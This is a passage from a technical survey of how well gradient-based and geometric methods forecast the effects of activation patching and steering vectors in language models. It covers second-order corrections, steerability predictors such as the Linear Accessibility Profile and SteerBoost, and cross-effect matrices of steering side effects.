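Researchers in 2026 tried to correct the forecast, or at least to identify when it is unreliable. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) calculate the second-order term for real networks. Differentiating the single number ∇M · δ gives the product Hδ without writing out H, which has over a million entries for an activation with 1,024 coordinates. On Pythia-410M, the whole calculation took 2.8 times as long as attribution patching.

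Zhang and Wang found that the curvature of the full network was 2 to 66 times larger than the curvature of the altered neuron's own activation function, and almost uncorrelated with it (r = 0.04). Correcting with only this local curvature gave errors above 750%. Their result is consistent with the finding about saturated attention, because they patched the outputs of attention heads, which come after the softmax, whereas saturation affects the queries and keys that go into it.

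Dividing the size of the second-order term by the size of the first-order forecast gives their reliability score:

R = |½ δᵀHδ| / |∇M · δ|

In the logistic example, R is 1.5 starting from −2 and 0.9 starting from 1, so both forecasts are suspect. Among 3,600 heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, an R threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the forecasts that were off by more than half. It flagged 40% of all components, but only 36% of the flagged forecasts were off by that much. These figures imply that about 3% of the unflagged forecasts were too, so a low R predicts a smaller error more reliably than a high R predicts a larger one.

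The score R is particularly convenient for steering because it grows in proportion to the steering strength α, so we can calculate it once for a vector and find the strength at which it reaches 0.3. In the logistic case starting from −2, R reaches 0.3 at a shift of about 0.8, where the forecast change is 0.08 and the true change is 0.11.

As a correction, the second-order term gives mixed results. Zhang and Wang tested it on prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the model should answer "Mary", and on factual questions. The table gives the average error for the five heads with the largest exact effects, as a percentage of the range of exact effects:

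| Model and task | First-order | Second-order | Second-order, five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

For Pythia-410M, the correction overshot and more than doubled the error, as a second-order term can when the shift is large. The last column shows the results of splitting the shift into five steps and recalculating the slope and curvature at each. In theory, the error is then inversely proportional to the square of the number of steps. In the logistic example, starting from −2, two steps give a forecast of 0.87 and four steps give 0.79, so the error falls from 0.11 to 0.03, close to the fourfold drop expected from doubling the steps.

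On the factual questions, the error hardly changed with more steps, though enough steps should eventually remove it. Integrated gradients, which averages the gradient at points along the same path, left an error of 40.6% on Gemma-2-2B, almost the same as the five-step correction. Since two different methods of accounting for curvature left nearly the same error, something other than curvature probably causes most of it.

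These corrections are also inefficient for forecasting the effect of one steering vector, because running the model once with the whole vector added takes less compute and gives the exact effect on M. Hδ depends on δ, so every vector needs its own extra backward pass, and the stepwise version requires running the model with part of the vector already added. The corrections are more useful for finding the range of strengths in which the linear forecast holds.

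The error of the linear approximation depends heavily on the kind of component. In Pythia-410M, the median first-order error was 4% for attention heads and 45% for the full residual stream. Adding the second-order term reduced these errors to 1% and 14%. Steering usually changes the residual stream, often by more than a patch does, so the error for heads understates the error to expect from steering.

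### Correcting the forecast with a few exact runs

Exact measurements of some components can reveal errors that other components share. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) is based on a pattern in these errors. In a GPT-2 example, four components accounted for 80% of the test error, and components with large errors on one set of prompts tended to have large errors on another.

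Their method has two versions. The single-prompt version measures a small sample of components exactly, chosen to include both small and large forecasts. It adds the median error in this sample to every unchecked forecast, and uses the remaining exact measurements on the components with the largest forecasts. In Gemma-2-9B, which has 14,336 neurons per layer, the method used 256 measurements per layer and lowered the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same time to check only the largest forecasts.

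The sample has to be representative. Applying the median error from the components with the largest forecasts to the other components increased the error in eight of nine settings.

The second version estimates each component's average error on earlier prompts and uses it to correct the gradient forecast of that component's average effect on new prompts. On factual questions, this cut the error of the averages by 75% to 79% in two Qwen models, without any exact measurement on the new prompts. Using the exact effects from the earlier prompts as the forecast was 6 to 15 times worse than the corrected gradient forecast, so the gradient still contributed a lot.

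On the task with names, the same correction raised the error by 52% for one of the two models. Zhang and colleagues think selection bias is the likely reason, because they had measured mainly components with large forecasts. A correction helps only if it has the same sign as the true average error and is less than twice its size. If forecasts are too low by 0.10 on average, adding 0.15 leaves an error of 0.05, but adding 0.25 leaves 0.15.

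### Saturation, normalisation and compensation

Three features of transformers make them respond differently to large interventions than to small ones. One is saturation, as in the logistic example. A linear forecast made on a flat part of the curve is too small if the intervention reaches a steeper part, and a forecast made on a steep part is too large if the intervention ends on a flat one. Similarly, once an attention head puts all its attention on one token, pushing further in the same direction has no more effect through that head.

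Normalisation layers rescale the activation before attention and the MLP read it. In simplified form, they divide h by its own length. Take h = (0, 1) and add α times the vector (1, 0). After normalisation, the two coordinates are

α/√(1 + α²) and 1/√(1 + α²)

At α = 4, the first-order forecast for the first coordinate is a rise of 4, but the actual rise is 0.97, and it cannot exceed 1 at any strength. The forecast for the second coordinate is no change, because its derivative at α = 0 is zero, but the coordinate falls from 1 to 0.24. A strong steering vector therefore weakens everything else in the next layer's input, and the first-order forecast misses this side effect.

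Kramár and colleagues discuss Nanda's suggestion to treat an activation's length as fixed when calculating the gradient. The suggestion assumes that an activation and its patched replacement usually have similar lengths, even when they point in different directions. This assumption is much less plausible for steering, since adding a long vector usually makes the activation longer.

Compensation occurs when later components change in a way that offsets the intervention. McGrath and colleagues, cited by Kramár and colleagues, called this the Hydra effect. The gradient includes compensation that begins with the smallest change, but not compensation that starts only after a threshold. Suppose a component outputs a = 2, and a later unit adds max(0, 1 − a) to that output, which contributes nothing as long as a is at least 1. The gradient implies that setting a to 0 will lower the total by 2, but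 the later unit then adds 1, so the total falls by only 1.

### A forecast that worked in one robot model and failed in another

These problems can matter much more in some models than in others. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, studied two models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They altered the instructions, for example by using a synonym, swapping "left" and "right", or deleting the text. They then patched the layers in the part of each model that generates the movements, and compared the approximate and exact effects of patching on the error in the predicted movement.

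The correlation between the forecasts and the exact effects was 0.946 in GR00T N1.7 but only 0.089 in π0.5, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Reversed directions produced the worst errors. At four layers of π0.5, the forecasts lay between 0.0002 and 0.0013, while the exact effects lay between −0.05 and −0.35, with the opposite sign and dozens of times larger in magnitude. Leaving out the reversed directions raised the correlation only to 0.097, so they don't explain the failure by themselves.

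Wulff and Cangelosi suggest that nonlinear effects build up over the layers and that a threshold or saturation may be involved. They also mention compensation as a possible reason for negative effects in late layers, but they tested none of these explanations. Whatever the cause, good agreement in one model is weak evidence of good agreement in another, even when both perform the same task. The only reliable check is to do a few exact runs on the model in question.

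### When the ranking survives

Forecasts with large errors can still rank interventions correctly. They reverse the order of two interventions only if the errors differ by more than the true effects do. An error shared by all the interventions doesn't change their order, and a few very large effects will usually still rank highest even when the forecasts are crude.

Zhang and Wang's results show that forecasts can be far off on the size of heads' effects and still put the heads in roughly the right order. On the factual questions, the forecasts for Gemma-2-2B had an error of 52% for the five most important heads, but Kendall's τ was 0.72 when all heads were ranked by their average effect over the prompts. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, so about 86% of pairs were in the right order. For Pythia-410M on the task with names, τ was only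 0.35, or about two thirds of pairs in the right order. The second-order correction hardly changed these overall rankings.

It mattered more for individual heads near the cut-off between important and unimportant. One GPT-2 head that detects repeated words had the seventh-largest exact effect among 144 heads, at 0.77. Its first-order forecast of 0.17 ranked it 27th, so testing only the top 20 would have missed it. The second-order forecast of 0.40 raised it to 12th. Its reliability score was 1.32, well above the threshold, so the score would have flagged the head without an exact run.

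Rankings are most trustworthy when each change is small. For about 2,500 SAE features at each of two layers of GPT-2, approximate and exact effects correlated above 0.999, although a few features with large effects can dominate a correlation. Kramár and colleagues recommend attribution patching for single neurons and heads, but are less sure about whole layers. By the same reasoning, a derivative forecast should rank steering vectors better at low strengths, and better when the candidates have similar reliability scores. A vector with a forecast near zero may have no effect, or large effects that cancel in the approximation. Anyone using the ranking to choose which vectors to run should therefore include some picked at random from the bottom of the list.

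## Predicting whether a steering vector will work

A derivative predicts a steering vector's effect on one prompt. Someone choosing a vector usually needs to know how well it will work across many prompts, and whether the behaviour can be steered at all.

### Steerability and reversed prompts

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, uses a measure of steerability that Tan and colleagues introduced in 2024. It applies to multiple-choice questions and starts from the logit difference between the two answers, m. Braun averages m over the test questions at seven steering strengths, from α = −1.5 to α = 1.5 in steps of 0.5, and fits a straight line through the seven averages. Steerability S is the slope of that line. Because the strengths are symmetric around zero, the least-squares formula reduces to

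S = (sum of α × average m at α) / (sum of α²)

and the denominator is 7. A slope of 2 means that raising α by 1 raises the logit difference by 2 on average.

The slope of the average equals the average of the slopes for the individual questions, so a few large gains can outweigh many losses. Three imaginary vectors, each tested on ten questions, have the same steerability:

| Vector | Effect of raising α by 1 | Steerability | Questions moved the wrong way |
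|---|---|---|---|
| A | +2 on all ten | 2 | 0% |
| B | +4 on six, −1 on four | 2 | 40% |
| C | +14 on two, −1 on eight | 2 | 80% |

For this reason, Braun and colleagues also report the share of reversed prompts, those on which steering at α = 1 lowers m. Across their 36 datasets, about a third of all prompts were reversed. The share in individual datasets ranged from 3% to about the 50% expected from a vector with no consistent effect. Even in the six most steerable datasets, where the average gain was between 2.1 and 3.2 logits depending on the prompt format, 9.5% to 22.5% of prompts were reversed.

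Neither number measures whether the model's answer changes. If m rises from −5 to −3, the probability of the desired answer goes from 0.7% to 4.7% (counting only the two answers), so the model will almost always answer as before. If m drops from 5 to 4 on a reversed prompt, the model still gives the desired answer.

It is also harder to predict how steering will affect an individual prompt than a whole behaviour. Braun compared seven prompt formats and found that mostly the same datasets were easy to steer in each, with correlations above 0.8 for many pairs of formats. Which individual prompts responded varied much more between formats, and some of the prompt-level correlations were negative.

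### Agreement and separation in the training activations

Building a difference-of-means vector already requires activations from positive and negative examples. Braun and colleagues tested whether the arrangement of those activations predicts how well the vector will work. They steered Llama 2-7B-Chat at layer 13 of 32. They built each vector from 250 pairs of texts that differed only in the answer at the end, then tested it on 500 other questions.

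Each pair gives a difference u, the activation with the matching answer minus the activation with the other answer. The steering vector v is the average of these differences. Directional agreement is the average cosine similarity between the differences and v:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

A cosine of 1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle and −1 the opposite direction. Suppose three pairs give the differences (3, 1), (3, −1) and (3, 0). Their average is (3, 0), and the average cosine is 0.97. If the differences are instead (3, 4), (3, −4) and (−3, 0), the average is only (1, 0), because they mostly cancel. The cosines are 0.6, 0.6 and −1, which average 0.07. Adding v moves activations in the opposite direction to the third pair's difference, so reversals on similar questions would not be surprising.

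Braun also compares the average length of the differences with the length of v. The ratio is about 2 for the most steerable datasets and above 4 for the least steerable. We can turn these ratios into approximate cosines. If every difference has the same length L, then since the average of u · v is v · v,

average cosine = |v|² / (L|v|) = |v| / L

which is the ratio turned upside down. The lengths varied fairly little within a dataset, so the average cosine was roughly 0.5 for the most steerable behaviours and below 0.25 for the least. Agreement is therefore only moderate even where steering works well.

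The number of pairs also affects the score. Each difference is part of the average v, so even unrelated differences have a positive cosine with it, about 1/√n for n pairs. This is about 0.06 for 250 pairs but 0.32 for ten, so a score from ten pairs can look high even when the differences share no common direction.

Separation is the other predictor. Braun and colleagues project every activation onto the line through the positive mean and the negative mean, and calculate the discriminability index:

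d′ = |positive mean − negative mean| / √(average of the two variances)

Suppose the positive and negative means are at 1 and −1. If each group has a standard deviation of 0.4, d′ is 5, and with bell-shaped distributions only 0.6% of the negative activations lie closer to the positive mean than to their own. If the standard deviation is 2, d′ is 1 and the figure is 31%. Steering at α = 1 moves the negative mean onto the positive mean in both cases, but in the second case the shift is only one standard deviation of the natural variation, so we can infer much less about the behaviour from a position on the line.

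Both predictors correlated significantly with the average effect and with the share of reversed prompts. With 36 datasets, a correlation of about 0.33 is enough for significance at the usual 5% level, so a significant predictor can still give imprecise forecasts. The experiments also covered only one model, one layer and one kind of question. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) offers some reassurance about the reliance on one model, because it found that simple measures of separation correlated with steerability across several model families, even after controlling for major confounders.

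The measured separation depends heavily on the direction along which one measures it. Braun trained two kinds of linear classifier on the activations, and for the less steerable behaviours both found directions with little or no overlap between positive and negative examples. This is unsurprising, because some direction can almost always split 1,000 activations perfectly in a space of 4,096 dimensions. Separation along one of the two classifier directions did not correlate significantly with separation along the steering vector, so Braun's conclusion that separation predicts steering whichever direction one projects onto seems too strong.

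A developer can use agreement between the training differences to compare behaviours when the prompt format is the same for all of them, but not to choose between formats. When Braun put an instruction for or against the behaviour before each question, the differences agreed much more closely, and vectors built from very few pairs were already stable, but they steered no better than vectors from other prompt formats. This is probably because every pair contained the same two instructions, so the differences shared whatever the instructions contributed, whether or not it affected the answer.

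### The Linear Accessibility Profile

Training activations can separate cleanly in a direction that has no effect on the output. Billa therefore starts from the output end, with a diagnostic he calls the Linear Accessibility Profile. It needs prompts whose correct answer is one token, such as "Paris is the capital of", and works as follows:

1. Run the unsteered model on the prompts and save the activation at every layer.
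2. Apply the logit lens, passing each saved activation through the model's final normalisation and output matrix.
3. At each layer, calculate A_lin = (prompts with the correct token ranked first in the whole vocabulary) / (all prompts).
4. Train a small MLP to adjust the activation before it reaches the output matrix, and count again. This gives A_mlp.
5. Subtract to get the probe gap, A_mlp − A_lin.

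Billa also adds small random vectors at each layer and measures how strongly the later layers amplify them. This measurement is used mainly to explain failures, and A_lin is the main predictor.

The two accuracies define three cases. If A_mlp is low, the model hasn't yet computed the answer at that layer, and Billa expects no steering method to work. If A_mlp is high but A_lin is low, the information is present but the output matrix can't decode it, and he expects a difference-of-means vector to fail, though a more flexible method might work. If A_lin is high, a difference-of-means vector should work. As a rule of thumb, he advises against steering when A_lin stays below 0.05 at every layer and considers it viable when its peak exceeds 0.1.

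The reasoning behind A_lin is that the last part of the network is roughly linear. If W is the output matrix and we ignore normalisation,

W(h + αv) = Wh + αWv

so the vector raises the tokens that have high scores in Wv. When the logit lens already reads the right answers from a layer's activations, the difference between two groups of those activations probably points toward one of the answers.

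In Billa's experiments on Gemma-2-2B, A_lin correlated with the steering effect across layers partly because both rise toward the end of the network. The correlation across the 26 layers was between 0.72 and 0.87 for five families of concepts, but the pooled correlation drops to 0.51 after controlling for layer number. Always steering at the second-to-last layer worked nearly as well as following A_lin, with the same effect in three families and a slightly smaller one in the other two (0.120 against 0.130, and 0.066 against 0.084). Both methods beat the common habit of steering in the middle of the network, which had almost no effect on these tasks. In a demonstration on the same model, a vector from London toward Paris left the completions unchanged at layer 13, but at layer 22 the model placed Big Ben in "the heart of Paris, France".

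How useful these results are for choosing concepts depends on how alike the concepts are. The correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 come from families that Billa constructed to match. Each has two possible answers, such as Europe and Asia, with about 22 items per answer and the same kinds of template. Across his original families, which mix arithmetic, geography, word sequences and analogies, the correlation was 0.18 and not significant (p = 0.54). Billa argues that differences in the number of answers, the prompts and the number of examples hide the relationship. That is plausible, but the concepts a developer wants to compare will often differ in these ways.

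Many of the matched concepts also have an A_lin close to zero and hardly steer, which raises the correlation but doesn't help anyone choose among the rest. Among concepts with A_lin above 0.1, the correlation stayed between 0.84 and 0.93 on three models but fell to 0.50 on Pythia-2.8B and 0.52 on Gemma-2-2B. Those two correlations come from nine and twelve concepts, too few to rule out a correlation of zero. So on those two models, the profile is better for screening out concepts that hardly steer than for ranking the rest. Model size doesn't explain the difference, since Qwen-1.5B, the smallest of the five, had the highest correlation.

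Steering sometimes fails even when A_lin is above the threshold. For odd and even numbers, A_lin reached 0.27 but steering did almost nothing. The token "odd" ranked below 13,000th of about 256,000 tokens in the vector's own scores, so the vector separated the two groups without favoring the answer token. Billa also lists gender as a failure, with a rise of only 0.012 in the probability of "she", and suggests that a starting probability of about 0.4 left little room for an increase. But his full results for the same model show a rise of 0.151 for gender, one of the largest, so this example is hard to interpret.

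The middle regime is the least well-supported part of the framework. Billa describes its concepts as nonlinearly encoded, but in his tests a linear classifier separated the target answers from the others with over 93% accuracy at every layer. Describing the concepts as "not yet aligned with the output" would fit the data better. A_mlp may also overestimate what the model has computed. On geography questions, the MLP reached 100% accuracy while the model answered only 60% correctly, so the MLP had probably learned some of the answers during its own training.

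The restriction to single tokens matters most for behaviours such as honesty or warmth, which have no single correct next word. Billa suggests averaging over tokens or using only the first one, but leaves systematic tests to later work. For refusal, he replaced A_lin with the separability of harmful and harmless prompts, which is close to the geometric approach. This separability had a correlation of 0.945 with the steering effect across eight layers of a small Llama model. The advice to steer where the logit lens succeeds may not apply to behaviours without a single correct next word. In Billa's tests, A_lin was zero for roughly the first three quarters of the network, but Braun and colleagues obtained sizeable effects at layer 13 of 32. Later layers can convert a vector into a form that the output matrix can decode.

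### Choosing SAE features by their effect on the output

An SAE provides thousands of directions to steer with. You can choose among them by looking at the texts that activate each feature, but steering with a feature that activates on a topic doesn't necessarily make the model write about that topic.

Suppose two features, with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), are both active on texts about Paris, and the output matrix has the row (2, 0.1) for the token "Paris" and (0.1, 1.5) for the token "in". Adding the first direction at α = 2 raises the logit of "Paris" by 4 and that of "in" by 0.2. Adding the second at the same strength raises "Paris" by 0.2 and "in" by 3. We can't tell from the texts which feature would better promote "Paris", but we can tell from the output matrix that it is the first.

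Billa tested this kind of score on difference-of-means vectors instead of SAE features. A vector's score for its target token correlated with its steering effect at 0.73 to 0.84 on three models. Computing the score doesn't require a steered run, but the score covers only the direct path to the output. A feature in an early layer may have most of its effect through later layers, and a derivative or a short trial run would then predict the effect better.

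*Look Before You Steer* (2026) compared several measures that are available before steering and found that geometric crowding, meaning how close a feature's direction lies to its neighbours, predicted how steerable the feature was. The prediction depended on crowding relative to the other features in the same SAE, and it also held in a larger SAE whose features were all closer together. How often features were active together was a poor predictor. Its correlation with steerability on Llama-3.1-8B was only −0.134, which the paper treats as only suggestive.

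### Predicting the outcome from the first few tokens

All the measures so far can be calculated before steering the model. Fan and colleagues' method requires steering it first, but predicts whether a full answer shows the concept and still makes sense, which is closer to what users care about.

They first built a dataset, ASTEER, from 150 concepts and 50 prompts. Fifty concepts concern surface form, such as emojis or capital letters, fifty concern features of the discourse, such as asking a clarifying question, and fifty concern personas, topics and overall framing. They steered three models of 1.7 to 3 billion parameters with difference-of-means vectors at 45 strengths and probe vectors at 18, which produced about 1.42 million answers (150 × 50 × 63 × 3). A language model labelled each answer as too weak (coherent but without the concept), successful, or too strong (incoherent or no longer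 an answer to the prompt). On a sample of 600 answers, its labels agreed well with those of human annotators (Cohen's κ of 0.83, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

The success rate rises and then falls as α increases. Its peak can be low even if every prompt is steerable. If one prompt succeeds only for α between 1 and 2, and another only between 3 and 4, no single strength works for both, so the success rate never exceeds 50%. The slope S can't be used to detect this problem, because a logit difference can keep rising after the text has become incoherent.

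Averaged over all steering strengths, 11% to 23% of answers were successful, depending on the model and the type of vector. Success rates were lowest for surface features, at 7% to 15%. Some of these features, such as "exactly three bullet points", require the model to keep count, and adding the same vector at every token is unlikely to make it do that.

The predictor, SteerBoost, has the steered model generate up to six tokens. It then runs the unsteered model on the same text and compares the two sets of activations at several layers and token positions. Because the text is identical, any difference comes from the steering. One feature is the cosine between v and that difference, which is 1 at the steered layer by construction and changes as later layers process the vector. Other features measure the size of the difference, the alignment of the steered activation with v, and how these quantities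 change from token to token. The remaining features are the length of v and the strength α. A series of decision trees, each correcting the errors of the trees before it, turns the features into a probability for each of the three labels.

Fan and colleagues score SteerBoost by macro-F1. For one label, precision is the share of predictions of that label that are correct, and recall is the share of true cases that the classifier finds. They combine into

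F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

and macro-F1 is the plain average of F1 over the three labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. Suppose 60 of 100 answers are too weak, 15 successful and 25 too strong, and a classifier calls every successful answer too weak but gets the rest right. Its accuracy is 85%. Its F1 is 0.89 for too weak, 1 for too strong and 0 for successful, so its macro-F1 is 0.63. The penalty is real, but a classifier that can't recognise a single success still gets a fairly high score.

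Fan and colleagues trained on 120 concepts and kept 30 out of training entirely. For difference-of-means vectors, the ranges across the three models were:

| Information used | New prompts, known concepts | Unseen concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Length of v and α only | 0.68–0.78 | 0.52–0.64 |
| Geometry of the first tokens only | 0.74–0.76 | 0.71–0.72 |
| All features | 0.80–0.81 | 0.69–0.72 |

The method in the top row needs no steered run. On one model it comes within 0.02 of the full classifier for known concepts, so a developer who already has records for a concept may gain little from reading the first tokens. On unseen concepts, the early activations add 0.08 to 0.17. Probe vectors were harder to predict, with scores of 0.65 to 0.69 on unseen concepts.

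SteerBoost detected breakdown more reliably than success. It caught 87% to 93% of the answers that were steered too strongly, but misclassified 20% to 37% of the successful ones as steered too weakly. The first two tokens accounted for over 75% of the feature importance in its trees, so most of the usable evidence appears almost immediately.

SteerBoost can be used only after someone has built the vector and started steering with it once at each candidate strength, so it is not strictly a forecast. Its natural use is to shorten the search for a good α. Fan and colleagues ranked the strengths by their predicted chance of success and generated full answers for up to 20 of them, stopping at the first success. This found a working strength about 98% as often as trying all of them, with about 11% of the generated tokens. Part of the saving comes from stopping early. By their figures, a search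 that tried strengths in ascending order until one succeeded used a little over a quarter of the tokens, and SteerBoost cut that by a further 60%. Both searches still need a judge to recognise a success.

### What each predictor needs

| Predictor | What it needs | What it forecasts | Where it was tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement and separation (Braun and colleagues) | Activations from positive and negative examples | Which behaviours steer strongly and with few reversals | 36 multiple-choice datasets, one model |
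| Linear Accessibility Profile (Billa) | Unsteered runs on prompts with one-token answers | Which concepts steer, and at which layer | 24 matched concepts, five models |
| Feature crowding (*Look Before You Steer*) | The directions of the SAE's features | Which features steer easily | SAEs for models of 2 to 9 billion parameters |
| SteerBoost (Fan and colleagues) | Labelled outcomes for other concepts, and up to six steered tokens per strength | Whether one answer will be too weak, successful or too strong | 150 concepts, three models |

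Measuring agreement and separation takes almost no extra compute, because anyone who builds a difference-of-means vector has already recorded the activations. The logit lens adds about 10% to the compute of an unsteered run and, by Billa's estimate, needs about one-thirtieth of the compute of trying every layer of a 32-layer model. It can also be run on a different model from the one being steered. A_lin on Qwen-1.5B predicted which concepts would steer on Llama-8B with a correlation of 0.85. This suggests that much of what A_lin measures is a property of the concept, such as how easily any model of this kind completes the prompts, rather than a property of the particular network.

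The correlations and the macro-F1 scores are not comparable, because the studies define success differently. Braun and colleagues, like Billa, measure changes in next-token logits or probabilities, so a change in the right direction counts even if the model would go on to write nonsense. Fan and colleagues count an answer only if it is coherent. A behaviour with high agreement and good separation is a sensible candidate for steering, but choosing α for free text still requires generating some steered text.

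## Predicting the side effects of steering

A forecast of a steering vector's side effects contains a prediction for each behaviour that might change, so testing it requires measuring all of those behaviours.

### The cross-effect matrix

Ong and colleagues arranged such measurements in a cross-effect matrix, with a row for each steered behaviour and a column for each measured behaviour. Each entry gives the change in the column's behaviour when the model runs with the row's steering vector. They studied 67 behaviours, ranging from humour and empathy to writing unit tests and refusing risky requests, in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B.

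A behaviour got a row only if its vector shifted that behaviour in the right direction, which left 52, 52 and 47 rows. The other behaviours still had columns, because steering can disturb a behaviour that no available vector controls. Side effects also appear only on prompts that can elicit them. For example, a model has no reason to refuse a request for a poem about the sea. The 96 test prompts are therefore divided into six sets of 16, which include coding tasks, messages from upset customers and borderline-harmful requests.

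For each vector, the researchers found the widest range of steering strengths at which the text stayed coherent, and generated answers at five evenly spaced strengths within it. A separate language model scored every answer for every behaviour, in most cases from 1 to 4. For one prompt, the effect of the vector on one behaviour is the slope of the least-squares line through the 20 scores:

slope = sum of (α − average α) × score / sum of (α − average α)²

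The matrix entry is the average slope over all prompts. Suppose the strengths are −0.02, −0.01, 0, 0.01 and 0.02, and the average scores at these strengths are 2.0, 2.1, 2.3, 2.4 and 2.7. The slope is 0.017/0.001 = 17. Some vectors tolerate a wider range of strengths than others, so Ong and colleagues multiply the slope by the width of the range to compare them. In this example, the result is 17 × 0.04 = 0.68 points.

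A straight-line fit misses any behaviour that rises at both ends of the range, because the two rises cancel in the slope. Among the significant effects, a test for curvature rejected the straight line in 12% to 23% of the prompt-level fits, compared with the 5% expected by chance. Curved fits explained only slightly more of the variance, so the slope is a reasonable summary for most pairs.

To separate side effects from noise, the researchers divided each entry by its standard error and set the threshold so that no more than about 5% of the accepted effects should be false alarms. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs passed. The median accepted effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points, whereas a random direction moved the scores by about 0.007. The largest effect on Gemma-3-4B was a 1.09-point rise in initiative after steering toward clear explanations of policy. Vectors differed widely in how many other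 behaviours they changed. On the same model, the initiative vector changed 36 and the vector for detecting harmful intent changed 9.

All of this depends on the judge model. A judge from another model family gave very similar rankings (ρ = 0.93), but there is less evidence from people. One of the researchers rated answers for 15 behaviours without seeing the judge's scores, and agreement with the judge ranged from 0.30 to 1.00. Only four behaviours reached the team's preset pass mark of 0.70.

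### One pattern behind many side effects

The side effects are far from independent. The simplest pattern a matrix can contain is a product,

effect of vector i on behaviour j = a(i) × b(j)

with one number for each vector and one for each measured behaviour. A single pattern of this kind accounts for about 64% of the variance in each of the three matrices. In this pattern, a(i) measures how strongly a vector pushes the model to elaborate. The number b(j) is positive for behaviours such as initiative, giving examples and building up an explanation in stages, and negative for punchy copy and minimal answers. One push toward longer explanations therefore shifts many scores at once.

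Ong and colleagues also estimated how many patterns matter, using the participation ratio:

(sum of σ²)² / (sum of σ⁴)

Each σ is the strength of one pattern. Four equally strong patterns give a ratio of 4, while strengths of 3, 1, 1 and 1 give 144/84, or about 1.7. With all measured behaviours on a common scale, the ratio was between 4.6 and 4.9, compared with 23 to 26 for shuffled matrices.

Overlapping definitions in the judge's instructions probably don't explain the dominant pattern. If they did, it should also dominate the scores of unsteered text, but there the strongest pattern explains only 9% to 10% of the variance. Answer length is at most a minor part of the explanation. Elaborate answers are longer, but a model of the side effects that used only length explained 11% to 19% of their variance.

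A forecast based only on the dominant pattern, elaboration, could do fairly well but would still miss a lot, because 43% to 50% of the individual significant effects lie mostly outside that pattern. More than half of the variation in safety-related side effects also lies outside it on the Gemma models, while most of that variation lies within it on Qwen.

### The case against comparing vectors

A common check before steering is to calculate the cosine similarity between the new vector and the vector for a behaviour that one wants to protect. Ong and colleagues argue that no check of this kind can work in general. Their argument has four steps:

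1. Cosine similarity is symmetric. The score for A and B equals the score for B and A, as it does for any measure of how alike two vectors are.
2. A symmetric score therefore gives the same forecast for the effect of steering A on behaviour B and for the effect of steering B on behaviour A.
3. Real effects often differ in sign. Among pairs in which both effects were significant, 18% to 26% had opposite signs.
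4. For each of those pairs, a symmetric score gets at least one sign wrong.

On Gemma-3-4B, for instance, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Opposite signs could arise by chance when an effect is close to zero, so the researchers tested both effects of each pair together. The opposite signs held for all 39 such pairs on Gemma-3-4B, 89 of the 90 they could test on Gemma-3-12B, and 46 of 53 on Qwen.

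A two-dimensional example shows how this can happen. Let the steering vectors be v_A = (1, 0) and v_B = (0, 1). Let r_A = (1, −0.5) and r_B = (0.5, 1) be the directions along which probes read the two behaviours. The change in a behaviour is the dot product of the steering vector with that behaviour's probe direction:

- Steering A changes B by v_A · r_B = +0.5.
- Steering B changes A by v_B · r_A = −0.5.

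Each vector works as intended, since v_A · r_A and v_B · r_B are both 1. The side effects are asymmetric because the direction that best changes a behaviour can differ from the direction that best reveals it. The cosine between v_A and v_B is 0, which would wrongly suggest no side effect in either direction.

The argument is valid, but symmetry alone doesn't explain why cosine similarity predicts so poorly. When a pair has opposite signs, a symmetric score still gets one of the two right. If it also got every other pair right, it would be correct on 87% to 91% of the signs. But in predictions for behaviours left out of the fit, cosine similarity explained only 6%, 1% and 19% of the variance on the three models. Much of the error must arise because comparing two steering vectors gives no information about how later layers use the activation.

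One variant, whitening, rescales the vectors so that directions in which natural activations vary a lot count for less. It explained 22% and 23% of the variance on the two Gemma models but did worse than plain cosine similarity on Qwen. A developer would need measured side effects to know which version to use.

### The propagation forecast

The alternative that Ong and colleagues propose treats the two behaviours differently. It represents the steered behaviour by its vector v and the measured behaviour by a probe direction r at a later layer. A matrix W estimates what the vector will have become by the time it reaches that layer. On Gemma-3-4B, steering takes place at layer 16 of 34 and the probes read layer 20. The forecast is

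predicted side effect = ⟨Wv, r⟩

where the angle brackets stand for the dot product. The sign predicts whether the behaviour will go up or down, and sorting by the value gives a ranking.

The researchers fit both parts using ordinary, unsteered text. For each text, they record the activations at the two layers and the judge's scores. One ridge regression finds the W that best predicts the later activation from the earlier one. A separate ridge regression for each behaviour finds the r that best predicts the judge's score from the later activation. Forecasting the effects of a new vector then takes one matrix multiplication and 67 dot products.

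To see what W contributes, suppose the layers in between turn v_A = (1, 0) into (1, −1). The forecast for behaviour B is then 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. Comparing v_A directly with r_B gives +0.5, because it ignores how those layers change v_A.

W can be wrong because a single matrix only approximates the layers it replaces. W is also unreliable for a steering vector that points in a direction along which natural activations hardly vary, like the regression on the three networks that behave identically on natural inputs.

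The probes can fail even if W is perfect. A probe for warmth only has to separate warm texts from cold ones, so it may rely on anything that accompanies warmth in ordinary writing, such as exclamation marks. Steering can change the exclamation marks without changing the warmth, or the reverse.

Ong and colleagues tested whether W or the probes cause more of the error. They steered the model, recorded the real shift at the later layer and gave it to the same probes. For new vectors, this changed the rank correlations from 0.35, 0.39 and 0.35 to 0.33, 0.45 and 0.34. Only Gemma-3-12B improved, so errors in W are not the main problem. They then kept the real shifts but refitted the probe directions to the measured side effects of the other vectors, and the correlations rose to between 0.65 and 0.70. The later activations evidently contain much more information about side effects than probes fitted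 to ordinary text extract. But refitting the probes requires measuring side effects, which a forecast is supposed to avoid.

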